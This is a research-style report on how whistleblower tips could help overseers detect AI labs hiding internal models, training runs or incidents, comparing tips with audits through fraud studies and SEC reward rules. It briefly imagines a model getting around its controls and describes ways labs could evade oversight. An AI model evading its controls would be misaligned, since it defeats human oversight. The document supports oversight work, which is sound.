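# Whistleblower tips as a way to uncover hidden activity at AI labs

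## What is a tip, and why would an overseer of an AI lab need one?

A tip is information about suspected wrongdoing or concealment that a person gives, unprompted by an audit, to someone who can act on it. Tips usually come from insiders, who are current or former employees, contractors or officers with direct knowledge of an organization's work. An insider who reports wrongdoing or danger is a whistleblower, whether the report goes to a manager or to an outside body. Tax and financial regulators in the United States already pay for such reports, and researchers now propose similar arrangements for AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The tips would go to overseers, meaning the regulators, inspectors, auditors or treaty bodies that check what a lab does.

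Suppose a lab finishes training a new model in March and never sells it. Several hundred of its engineers use the model every day to write code and run experiments for the next one. In June the lab sends its overseer a list of its models, which includes only the three that customers can buy. An inspector visits, picks two of the three, reruns the lab's safety tests and questions the staff responsible. The results and answers match what the lab said, so the inspector accurately reports no discrepancies. The overseer still doesn't know that the fourth model exists.

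The inspector made no mistake here. An auditor typically draws a sample from a set of records and checks it against the facts. This can show that a record is false, but it is much worse at showing that a record is missing, because the lab supplies the records. Checking the three listed models more carefully would not reveal a fourth, but an engineer who uses the fourth model can tell the inspector that it exists.

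*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, uses the name "portfolio blindness" for this error, in which the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system, for perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and largely accept the company's statements. At the second, they spend months and gather their own evidence, which might cost $1 million or more, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Neither level can detect an undisclosed training run. The third, a multiyear engagement, could find major undisclosed runs, given adequate accounts of how the company used its chips. Only the fourth aims to defeat determined deception. In January 2026 the proposal described the third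 level as very difficult and the fourth as infeasible, so only the first two were within reach. Even the fourth level, as proposed, includes bounties for whistleblowers who disclose unaccounted-for computing power.

The case above is invented, but heavy internal use of an unreleased model has happened. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite a statement by the lab Anthropic that its staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of development. If Anthropic had not chosen to disclose this, an overseer would have had trouble finding out, for reasons that Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market without its maker's help, because users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. None of this happens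 with a model that stays inside the company. Legal powers to demand information don't fully solve the problem, because officials have to know what to ask for and from whom. One federal bill would let officials demand code and training data, but Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could still run a capable internal system for years in breach of it, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal the system. Their argument rests on a reading of laws and bills rather than on a known case of a hidden model, though a model that was hidden successfully would not be known.

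### How a tip differs from other information

A tip differs from an audit finding because the person giving it, rather than the auditor, chooses the subject. Interviews with staff fall somewhere in between. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) distinguishes interviews, in which staff may reveal a violation unintentionally through an inconsistency, from whistleblowing, in which they reveal it on purpose. It also suggests that labs send staff on regular visits to a building the overseer controls, so that a visit doesn't mark anyone out as an informant. The two methods can overlap on these visits, since an employee who volunteers something nobody asked about has given a tip, even though the appointment was routine.

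A leak to the press differs from a tip in who receives it. A journalist can publish but can't demand records or enter a data center, and the lab learns of the story at the same time as the overseer. Insiders and the researchers who study them don't always separate the two. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, including some who went to newspapers. Half made their first report inside the organization and at least 83 percent made their last one to an outsider, so someone who talks to a reporter may well have tried a manager first.

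According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most of what outsiders learn about AI developers' practices is information the developers deliberately disclose, by choice, by industry custom or because a law requires it. More disclosure would help with internal models too. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it puts a substantially more capable or riskier model to internal use. The report would cover the fourth model if the lab complied, but a lab that left the model off one list could also leave it out of the report.

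Complaints from outside victims help least. A customer harmed by a model can describe the harm but seldom its cause, and if a model has no customers, fewer people outside the company can complain about it.

### What a lab might hide, and who inside would know

"Hidden activity" covers several different things, and the number of people who know about them varies a good deal.

Baker and colleagues list the staff who would know about different violations, such as an undeclared training run. Training is the stage at which a developer produces a model from data, and for a frontier model it can occupy thousands of specialized chips for months. If the run uses known chips, the list includes the researchers and engineers who do the work, the officials who order it and the people who manage the computing cluster. If the lab hides the chips as well, the list also includes construction and maintenance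 crews, suppliers of equipment and energy, and finance, procurement and legal staff. Baker and colleagues also counted the contributors whom developers had credited on earlier models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts give only a rough idea of how many people work on a model, because developers define "contributor" differently and probably leave out people such as data center staff.

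Even more people may know about a model that is used internally, since everyone who works with it knows that it exists. But an engineer can use a model without knowing what the lab told its overseer. In the case above, hundreds of people know about the fourth model, but perhaps only the few who drafted the list know that the list is incomplete. Kwon and Casper similarly write that whistleblowing depends on insiders recognizing a problem and understanding its regulatory significance. To address this, Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read, in confidence, the parts of the lab's declarations that concern their own work. An employee who suspected nothing may then notice that a declaration doesn't match the work she does.

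A secret project serving a few leaders is a harder case because few people may know about it. Charnock and colleagues mention the concern that people within a lab could use highly capable internal systems to concentrate power, without outside oversight. Besides the leaders, the people who know might be a handful of chosen engineers and whoever allocates chips and grants access to systems. The person allocating chips may see only a block of computing power with an uninformative label. Physical evidence may not make up for the shortage of witnesses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that such research needs relatively few chips. It therefore recommends secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects.

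A concealed incident could be the theft of a model or a model getting around its controls. Security staff or the engineers on duty would most likely notice it first, then tell managers and lawyers. Everyone else may hear only that a system was down for the afternoon. Unlike the other kinds of hidden activity, an incident can be over within hours, so an inspector who arrives a month later would have only logs to examine, if the lab kept them.

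### What tips can do for an overseer

The most obvious use of a tip is initial detection, which means bringing a concealed act to the attention of someone who investigates it. Fraud examiners credit tips with uncovering 43 percent of the cases they study. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders, and nearly all of them understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it, but detection was not always quick. Where wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end, it typically lasted about three years. The sample comes from lists of famous cases in which somebody spoke up, so it can't show how often insiders stay silent.

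Tips can also supply evidence in an investigation that is already open. An overseer may suspect a hidden training run because a data center draws more power than its declared work would explain. An insider can identify the project, the dates and the people to interview, which the power data alone doesn't reveal. Insiders can expose attempts to defeat other checks, too. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. The developer might need to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, and that company's employees could report the project.

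The prospect of a tip can deter a lab from hiding activity, even if nobody ever sends one. Suppose that concealment is worth $50 million to a lab and that the penalty on discovery is $400 million. If the lab's leaders put the chance of discovery at 5 percent, the expected penalty is $20 million, which is less than they gain from concealment. At 20 percent, the expected penalty rises to $80 million, which is more than they gain. Beri and Baker apply the same reasoning to international agreements, where a whistleblower program could make cheating less attractive by raising the chance that others find out. They add that the gains from breaking a rule may be especially large in AI, so penalties would have to be large too. Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the hidden projects that leaders decided against. Leaders who fear a report could also tell fewer people about a hidden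 project instead of being honest about it.

### The parts of a whistleblower program

Any whistleblower program needs a channel, protection, an incentive and someone who follows up.

The channel may be internal, leading to the employer, or external, leading to an outside body. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. An external channel has to work even if the employer opposes it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that a determined violator might physically or digitally block employees from contacting the authority. Encryption gives little help to someone whose employer controls the computer or watches the room, so Baker and colleagues favor in-person visits.

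Protection means shielding whistleblowers from dismissal, demotion, lawsuits or other retaliation for a report. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation. Anonymity helps prevent it, while a legal remedy helps only after it has happened.

The incentive may be an award, a share of the money that the authorities collect from the wrongdoer. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that some statutes give whistleblowers only a right to sue over retaliation, while others add a financial reward. Money is rarely the only motive. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87 percent of their 30 cases and a financial one in 27 percent, although few of the whistleblowers had access to a formal reward.

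Follow-up is easy to neglect. Someone with the authority to check the tip has to read it and judge whether it is credible. At least 40 percent of the whistleblowers in the sample had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on what they said. Beri and Baker also cite criticism of the whistleblower program at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, where a staff of 30 to 50 has had to sift tens of thousands of tips a year.

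### Security and the number of witnesses

A tip requires an insider who knows something, and labs have good reasons to limit how many do. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, with many more cases suspected. A thief who gets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. A natural defense is compartmentalization, which limits knowledge of a project to the people who need it for their work. This leaves fewer people who could steal the model, but also fewer who could report it.

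Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and a small organization among the ways to evade whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues also worry about violations that involve only a small group of vetted and closely watched people, which a lab might choose for security reasons. An overseer who presses a lab to guard its models more closely may therefore unintentionally reduce the number of people who could send a tip. How small the group could be depends partly on how the model is trained. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a small team could in principle train a model inside a single secure facility, but that spreading the work across hundreds or thousands of sites takes many more people. Automation may shrink the group further as AI systems take over engineering work, though Baker and colleagues expect that some people would remain, including organizational leaders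 and the staff who build and maintain data centers.

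## Do tips uncover more corporate fraud than audits do?

Among detected frauds, tips start more cases than audits do. The usual evidence is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), part of a survey series by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. The examiners attributed 43 percent of their cases to tips, 15 percent to internal audits and 2 percent to external audits. An academic study of large American companies found a smaller role for employees, but still a larger one than for auditors. Both studies leave out undetected frauds, which is a serious gap for an overseer who wants to know whether an AI lab is hiding something.

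### The fraud examiners' survey

Between July and September 2025, ACFE asked its Certified Fraud Examiners to describe the largest occupational fraud each had investigated since January 2024. Occupational fraud means using one's job to enrich oneself at an employer's expense. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402, covering 143 countries and territories. The United States and Canada supplied 43 percent of the cases.

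The survey's cases are not a random sample of frauds, because examiners chose whether to answer and each described only one case. About 59 percent worked in-house, investigating fraud for their own employer. Company hotlines tend to send reports to people in that job, while frauds discovered by the police or a regulator may never reach them. The survey may therefore overstate the share of frauds found through tips, by an unknown amount.

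After tips and internal audits, the most common source was management review, in which a manager checks subordinates' work or accounts, at 13 percent. Examining documents and reconciling accounts each uncovered 5 percent of cases, and 4 percent were found by accident. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) also attributed 43 percent of cases to tips, and employees sent 52 percent of those tips, compared with 55 percent in 2026.

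Customers sent 21 percent of the 2026 tips and vendors 11 percent, while 14 percent were anonymous. If employees sent 55 percent of the tips, and tips started 43 percent of the cases, then employee tips started about 24 percent of all cases. That is still more than the 17 percent started by internal and external audits together, but the gap is much smaller than the one between all tips and audits. The 24 percent is also the more useful figure for an overseer of AI labs, since a model used only inside a lab has no customers.

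External auditors' 2 percent isn't due to a shortage of external audits. About 83 percent of the organizations had outside auditors for their financial statements, which is more than the 73 percent that had a hotline. But these auditors check whether the statements as a whole are accurate, and a theft of $100,000 may be too small to affect the accounts of a large company. The frauds that they did uncover were bigger. In ACFE's statistical table, the median loss was $334,000 where an external audit uncovered the fraud, and $138,000 for both tips and internal audits. (A chart in the same publication gives somewhat different medians, including $375,000 for external audits.)

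The typical fraud exposed by a tip had lasted 12 months, the same as for internal audits and shorter than the 18 months for external audits. Automated transaction monitoring and surveillance typically caught fraud sooner, after 7 and 6 months, but each accounted for very few cases.

### Hotlines and training

Organizations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without one. They also found frauds sooner, after 11 or 12 months (two of ACFE's charts differ) instead of 17. In its 2018 edition, ACFE reported that tips uncovered 46 percent of cases at organizations with hotlines and 30 percent at those without.

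Hotlines probably help, but these comparisons are weak evidence that they do. Of the organizations with at least 100 employees, 85 percent had a hotline, compared with 24 percent of the smaller ones. The larger organizations were also more likely to have every other control that ACFE asked about, so those controls may explain the differences associated with hotlines. Surprise audits were associated with even larger differences, with a median loss of $74,000 instead of $149,000 and a duration of 8 months instead of 16. If the hotline figures proved that hotlines work, the same reasoning would show that surprise audits work better.

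The evidence on training is weaker than ACFE suggests. ACFE states that employees at organizations with fraud training were more than twice as likely to send a tip that exposed a fraud. It bases this on the finding that 71 percent of the employees who sent such tips had received training and 29 percent had not. However, 67 percent of all the organizations in the study trained their employees, so about 67 percent of the tips would have come from trained employees even if training had no effect. After adjusting for this, employee tips were only about 1.2 times as common where employees had training (71/67 divided by 29/33). Losses were lower at organizations that trained both staff and managers ($84,000, against $150,000 at those that trained neither), but the problem with the hotline figures applies here too.

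### Frauds at large American companies

The academic study is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. The figures below are from the October 2009 manuscript. The economists began with 2,171 class actions from 1996 to 2004 in which shareholders claimed that a company had misled them. Lawyers file such a suit after almost any sharp fall in a share price, so a major fraud at a large company is unlikely to escape one. Removing suits with no merit was harder. The economists kept American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped cases that judges dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. After a few more exclusions they had 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, since the companies settled before any verdict.

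For each case, the economists read about 800 news articles to work out who set off the revelation, and they sometimes disagreed with the press. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which had raised the alarm earlier, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. They also reassigned some cases to short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, if bets against the company had risen unusually in the preceding months. To check their dates, they looked at share prices, which fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the revelation.

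In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's management or board revealed the problem, often after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The percentages usually quoted from the study exclude these cases and cover only the other 152.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Share when larger penalties count for more | Share in the 2007 working paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% | 19% |
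| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% | |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% | |
| News media | 13.2% | 23.5% | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% | 16% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 6.6% | 5.7% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% | |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% | |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% | |

The last column comes from the abstract of the 2007 working paper, in which Dyck and colleagues reported slightly different shares. They had 230 cases at that stage, according to *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Employees come first in both versions. Among the five published figures, the auditors' share changed most, falling from 14 percent to 10.5 percent.

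In this study, too, employees revealed more frauds than auditors did, 26 compared with 16. But employees account for only about one case in six, or one in eight if the 64 internal cases are included. Dyck and colleagues conclude that detection depends on many kinds of people, none of whom dominates. Part of their explanation is that an employee may learn of a fraud simply by doing her job, while a short seller or an official has to search for it.

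Auditors also see a company from the inside, but they have little to gain from exposing a client. Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost that client soon afterward, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud someone else exposed. There was no clear evidence that the auditors who revealed fraud won new clients as a result. Dyck and colleagues also cite the head of a large accounting firm, who explained that an audit relies on information the company provides. An inspector who checks a lab's list of models likewise relies on information from the lab.

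Auditors revealed a larger share of frauds after their incentives changed. In 2002 Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audit and gave independent directors control over hiring auditors. Auditors revealed 7 of the 114 frauds that ended before the act (6 percent) and 9 of the 38 that ended afterward (24 percent). The employees' share fell from 18 to 13 percent, even though the act also protected whistleblowers. These numbers are small, and so much changed around 2002 that the economists could not isolate the act's effect. But the increase suggests that the auditors' low share is not a fixed limit on what audits can find.

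### What employees gained and lost by reporting

Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. Such suits are most likely in industries that bill the government heavily, and health care is the main one in this sample. Employees revealed 41 percent of the health-care frauds and 14 percent of the others. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues allowed for heavier regulation and for flatter hierarchies, in which more employees might see what executives do. They also found no excess of meritless shareholder suits against health-care companies, an excess that might be expected if rewards encouraged false accusations.

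This is some of the better evidence that money brings insiders forward, but the 41 percent is only 7 of 17 cases. If someone else had revealed two of those seven frauds, the share would have been 29 percent. The rewards in three settled cases were also very large, at $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, and came after waits of five to ten years. Smaller awards might not have the same effect, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's current awards follow different rules.

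In 82 percent of the cases in which employees gave their names, they alleged that as a result the company had fired them, they had quit under pressure or their responsibilities had changed significantly. Employees stayed anonymous in 37 percent of the employee cases according to the paper's detailed results, although its introduction gives 45 percent. Jim Alderson, who exposed the hospital company Quorum, won the $70 million but lost his job and moved through five towns in ten years. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, came across misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. His co-workers turned against him, and he later said that he wouldn't blow the whistle again.

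Galatis probably has more in common with a potential whistleblower at an AI lab than an accountant does, because his concern was safety rather than accounting. Dyck and colleagues also point out that the people in their sample had decided speaking up was worthwhile. Employees who expected worse treatment or a smaller reward may have kept quiet and so be missing from the data.

### Why the studies disagree

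Much of the gap between 43 percent and 17 percent comes from what each study counts. ACFE counts tips from anyone, including customers and vendors, while the 17 percent covers only employees. ACFE's figure for employees alone is about 24 percent.

The studies also look at different moments. ACFE asks how investigators first learned of a fraud, which may have been long before the public did. Dyck and colleagues look for whoever made it public. They may have credited a newspaper when an employee had secretly called its reporter, and they acknowledge that this could understate employees' role. They may also overstate it in some cases. They credit employees with exposing the fraud at Cendant, a travel and real estate company, where accounting staff found it while integrating a newly acquired firm, which sounds more like an audit than a tip.

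The two sources also cover different kinds of fraud. About 90 percent of ACFE's cases involve the theft or misuse of an organization's assets, with a median loss of $100,000, and 6 percent involve false financial statements. In a typical ACFE case, the organization is the victim and its managers would like to know about the fraud. Whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a hotline most often chose their direct supervisor. In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, the company's leaders had allegedly deceived its investors. An employee who told a manager might have been telling someone who was involved, or who answered to someone who was. Misconduct at the top also seems harder to expose. In ACFE's data, frauds by owners and executives typically lasted 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees.

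The share of frauds credited to any one source also depends partly on who else is watching the company, which varies with its size. In ACFE's survey, 37 percent of the cases occurred at organizations with annual revenue below $50 million. Few outsiders watch a company that small, so tips make up a large share of the frauds detected there. Analysts, short sellers and business reporters all study large listed companies, and each group exposes some frauds that an employee might otherwise have exposed.

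### Which study is closer to a lab hiding a project?

If a lab's leaders conceal a model from an overseer, the large-company study is the better comparison, because the organization itself is doing the deceiving and an insider who wants to stop it probably has to report it outside. Not all of the frauds in that study involved false accounts. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, note that 35 percent of the cases involved a failure to tell investors about some other violation of the law. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, had fixed prices with its rival Christie's and did not disclose that its revenue depended on the price-fixing. There was no accounting violation for an auditor to find. A lab that leaves a model off its list is doing something similar.

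The comparison is far from perfect, because listed companies have watchers that an unlisted lab lacks. Analysts, short sellers and shareholders revealed 48 of the 152 frauds. They had published accounts to study, and the short sellers and shareholders also had money at stake. A hidden model may leave no trace in any published figure. Without those 48 cases, employees would account for 26 of the remaining 104, or 25 percent, but they would have exposed no more frauds than before, and up to 48 others might have stayed hidden.

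Industry regulators offer a more encouraging precedent for overseers. They revealed 20 of the frauds, and Dyck and colleagues mention that a regulator can come across a fraud while using its powers to demand information for an unrelated purpose. An official who asks a lab about its electricity use or security might likewise learn of a model she wasn't looking for.

ACFE's survey would be the better guide if a few employees ran a project without their leaders' knowledge, perhaps by diverting some of the lab's chips. The lab would then be a victim and would have good reason to act on an internal report. An overseer who suspects the leaders themselves can't rely on the lab to act on such a report.

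### The frauds that nobody found

Both studies cover only detected frauds, so neither shows that tips expose most concealed fraud. If 43 percent of detected frauds were found through a tip, tips expose a smaller share of all frauds, and the more frauds go undetected, the smaller that share is.

In their 2023 paper, Dyck and colleagues estimate this by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron. About a fifth of large listed American companies used Andersen in 2001. These companies had to find new auditors after the Enron scandal, which also gave reporters, investors and short sellers reason to suspect them. This extra scrutiny started at the end of November 2001. The economists compared how often frauds that had begun before then came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies.

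To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose old frauds emerge at 3 percent of Andersen's former clients and at 1 percent of other companies. If both groups committed fraud equally often, at least 3 percent of the other companies committed it too, so ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of the frauds. The true share could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients probably missed some.

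The best estimate from the real data was that 33 percent of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. It averages the results for the two measures that suited the method best, which were frauds that auditors exposed and corrections to published accounts. For securities fraud in general, which is closer to what the earlier study covered, the estimate was 47 percent. A 2014 draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, had put detection at only a quarter. The method also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies before 2001. Earlier research supports this, having found that Andersen's clients had not needed to correct their accounts more often than similar companies. It seems reasonable to think that at least half of such frauds stay hidden, and perhaps two thirds.

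Tips can uncover more than twice as many frauds as audits do and still miss most frauds. If, for example, 33 of every 100 frauds come to light and ACFE's percentages apply to those 33, tips uncover about 14, audits about 6 and other methods the remaining 13. The other 67 stay hidden, so tips miss about 86 of the 100. Employees send about 8 of the 14 tips. With the shares from the large-company study, employees would uncover only about 4 of the 100 frauds. This example combines studies of quite different frauds, so its numbers are not estimates.

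Better channels and protection might let tips uncover a similar share of the 67, depending on why those frauds stayed hidden. Suppose that dozens of employees knew about each of 60 of the 100 frauds, that only two or three people knew about each of the other 40, and that all 14 tips concerned the first group. Tips would then have uncovered 23 percent of the widely known frauds and none of the closely held ones, but they would still account for about 43 percent of the 33 detected cases in a survey. An overseer who worries about a compartmentalized project needs the rate for closely held secrets, which these studies can't provide.

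### What the comparison leaves out about audits

Counts of detected cases also leave out the frauds that audits prevent. A purchasing manager who expects an auditor to check his invoices may decide not to forge any. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this prevention with their data. ACFE's figures on surprise audits are consistent with deterrence, since a person who fears an unannounced check might steal less, but they could also reflect quicker detection or better management in general. Tips can also deter fraud, and nobody has measured whether tips or audits deter more of it.

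Audits and tips also affect each other. Suppose an auditor's question about a strange payment prompts a clerk who has known about the fraud for months to call the hotline. An examiner might well record this as a tip, although she would not have called without the audit. Conversely, an anonymous call might lead internal auditors to an account they would otherwise have skipped. A survey that assigns each fraud to a single method can't show how often either happens. If the first pattern is common, inspections of AI labs could uncover more than the discrepancies inspectors find themselves, because they give staff a reason to report what they know and someone to report it to.

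The Andersen episode is probably the strongest reason not to dismiss audits. The frauds had all started before the extra scrutiny did, and no tip had yet exposed them. The estimate for frauds that auditors exposed was 29 percent, which implies that auditors exposed fraud more than three times as often at Andersen's former clients as elsewhere. Some of the new auditors may have had help from employees, but auditors with a reason to look harder seem to have been able to find a lot of hidden fraud.

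Those auditors, though, could review existing accounts and knew roughly what a complete set should contain. An inspector looking for an unlisted model at an AI lab may have no such records, unless the lab has to account for its use of chips.

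## How does the SEC whistleblower program work, and do rewards help?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects in cases their tips helped it win. Congress created the program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a response to the financial crisis. By the end of September 2023, the SEC had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people. Research suggests that such rewards bring in useful information and deter some fraud. But the awards depend on money collected from companies that break securities law, and an AI lab that hides a model from its overseer may not have broken that law.

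### How a tip becomes an award

Suppose an accountant at a software company finds that her employer has recorded $60 million of sales that never happened. She can send the SEC a tip through its website, under her own name or anonymously. To stay anonymous and still be eligible for an award, she needs a lawyer to submit the tip for her. The lawyer checks who she is and keeps her signed form, and the SEC doesn't need her name until it is ready to pay her.

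The SEC also protects the identities of whistleblowers who give their names. In April 2026 it awarded one person more than $50 million in a case about a company that had misled investors about the success of one of its units. The order did not name the whistleblower or the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

Enforcement staff decide whether to investigate the tip. *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, suggests that staff are most likely to pursue tips that concern significant violations and come with documents. The accountant's tip would have a better chance if she could name the fake customers and say where the company keeps the contracts. If she wrote only that the company's growth looked suspicious, staff would have little to check.

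Once an investigation is open, staff can demand the company's records and question its executives under oath. They may also repeatedly ask the whistleblower for help. Pugsley Wood (2026), another law firm, describes a client whose tip led the SEC to open an investigation. The client then gave a detailed interview, answered further questions, identified several witnesses and helped get an important one to cooperate. The client's award was $3.5 million, including a share of what the authorities collected in a related criminal case.

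The accountant has to apply for her award. When a case ends with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and she has 90 days to file a claim. Staff make a preliminary recommendation, which she can contest, and the commissioners then decide. She can appeal a rejection to a federal court, but she can't appeal the percentage she is awarded if it is within the legal range.

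The SEC denies most claims for whistleblower awards. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275 in the year that ended in September 2025, so about 15 percent succeeded. People can claim an award in a case that their tip had nothing to do with, so the 275 had not necessarily all exposed a fraud. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025.

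### Who qualifies

A whistleblower must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful case.

"Voluntarily" means before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the subject. If an SEC lawyer calls the accountant on Monday with questions about the sales and she sends a tip on Tuesday, she is probably too late. The rule rewards people for telling the SEC something it didn't know to ask about. If a program for AI labs copied this rule, an engineer who first mentioned an unlisted model in answer to an inspector's question might get nothing, even though her answer was the only reason the inspector knew the model existed.

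"Original information" has to come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis. The SEC must not already have it from someone else, and she can't simply copy it from a newspaper or a court filing. Because analysis counts, outsiders can qualify. An investor who works out from published accounts that the software company couldn't have made its reported sales may have original information, even though every document she used was public.

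The information must also contribute to the case. The SEC denies claims when the tip never reached its enforcement staff or when they did not use it. A whistleblower who sends an accurate tip can therefore receive no award if a colleague sent a better one earlier.

The SEC generally doesn't give rewards for information that compliance officers and internal auditors learn through their work, so that the people who run a company's internal checks don't bypass those checks to get a reward. There are exceptions, including one for staff who reported the problem internally and then waited at least 120 days. At an AI lab, a similar exclusion could apply to everyone who knows that the lab's list of models is incomplete, if the only people who know are those who drafted it.

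### What a $20 million case pays

If the SEC collects $20 million from the software company, the accountant receives between $2 million (10 percent) and $6 million (30 percent). If two whistleblowers qualify, they share a total within that range.

The percentage applies to what the SEC collects, not to what it orders the company to pay. If the company goes bankrupt after paying only $3 million of the $20 million, the award is between $300,000 and $900,000. In fiscal 2025 the SEC recognized a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and documents, and saved its staff a lot of time, but it paid no award because it had collected nothing by the time of its final order.

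In smaller cases, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30 percent, unless she behaved badly or gave only limited help. This rule applies when the SEC doesn't expect a 30 percent award to exceed $5 million. That limit is reached at about $16.7 million in collections, so the accountant's case is slightly too large. As a result, a smaller case can bring a larger award. A whistleblower in a $15 million case would normally receive $4.5 million, while the accountant would receive $4 million if the SEC settled on 20 percent.

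In larger cases, the size of an award usually depends most on how significant the information was. The SEC may also pay more to someone who helped its staff or used the company's internal reporting system, and less to someone who took part in the fraud or waited too long to report it. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had participated in the misconduct or profited from it.

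### Protection from employers

SEC whistleblowers have two main protections. One deals with attempts to keep them quiet and the other with punishment after they have spoken.

Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. It specifically bars enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to do so. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000. KBR had required witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC didn't need to show that the statement had silenced anyone, and it didn't know of anyone who had been silenced.

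The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, paid $225,000 over agreements that made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. Employees who signed could still contact the SEC, but the agreements removed their financial reason to do so. Whistleblowers at OpenAI relied on the same rule in a 2024 complaint to the SEC about the company's staff agreements.

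A rule like this needs an agency willing to enforce it. *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists whistleblower-rule violations among the kinds of cases absent from the SEC's results that year.

The law also protects employees by letting them sue an employer that fires, demotes or harasses them for reporting to the SEC. An employee can ask a federal court for her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. If she earned $200,000 a year and spent two years out of work, she could recover $800,000 plus interest, which is twice the $400,000 she lost.

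The Supreme Court limited this remedy in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty, a company that owns data centers. He told senior managers, but not the SEC, that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him soon afterward. The Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, so the court ruled unanimously that Somers did not qualify for the act's remedy. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect employees of listed companies who report internally, but it gives them only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and Somers had missed the deadline.

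The SEC may increase an award if the whistleblower used the company's internal reporting system, but under the ruling, an employee who reports only to her manager has no claim under Dodd-Frank if the company then fires her. She is safest if she tells the SEC before she tells her employer, or at the same time. An AI lab employee who raises a concern internally first, as half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample did, would face the same risk under a law that defined "whistleblower" the same way.

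### Awards since 2023

The SEC has awarded whistleblowers much less in recent years than it did in fiscal 2023. The table combines figures from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* with counts of award recipients from Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026) and Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The average is the total divided by the number of recipients.

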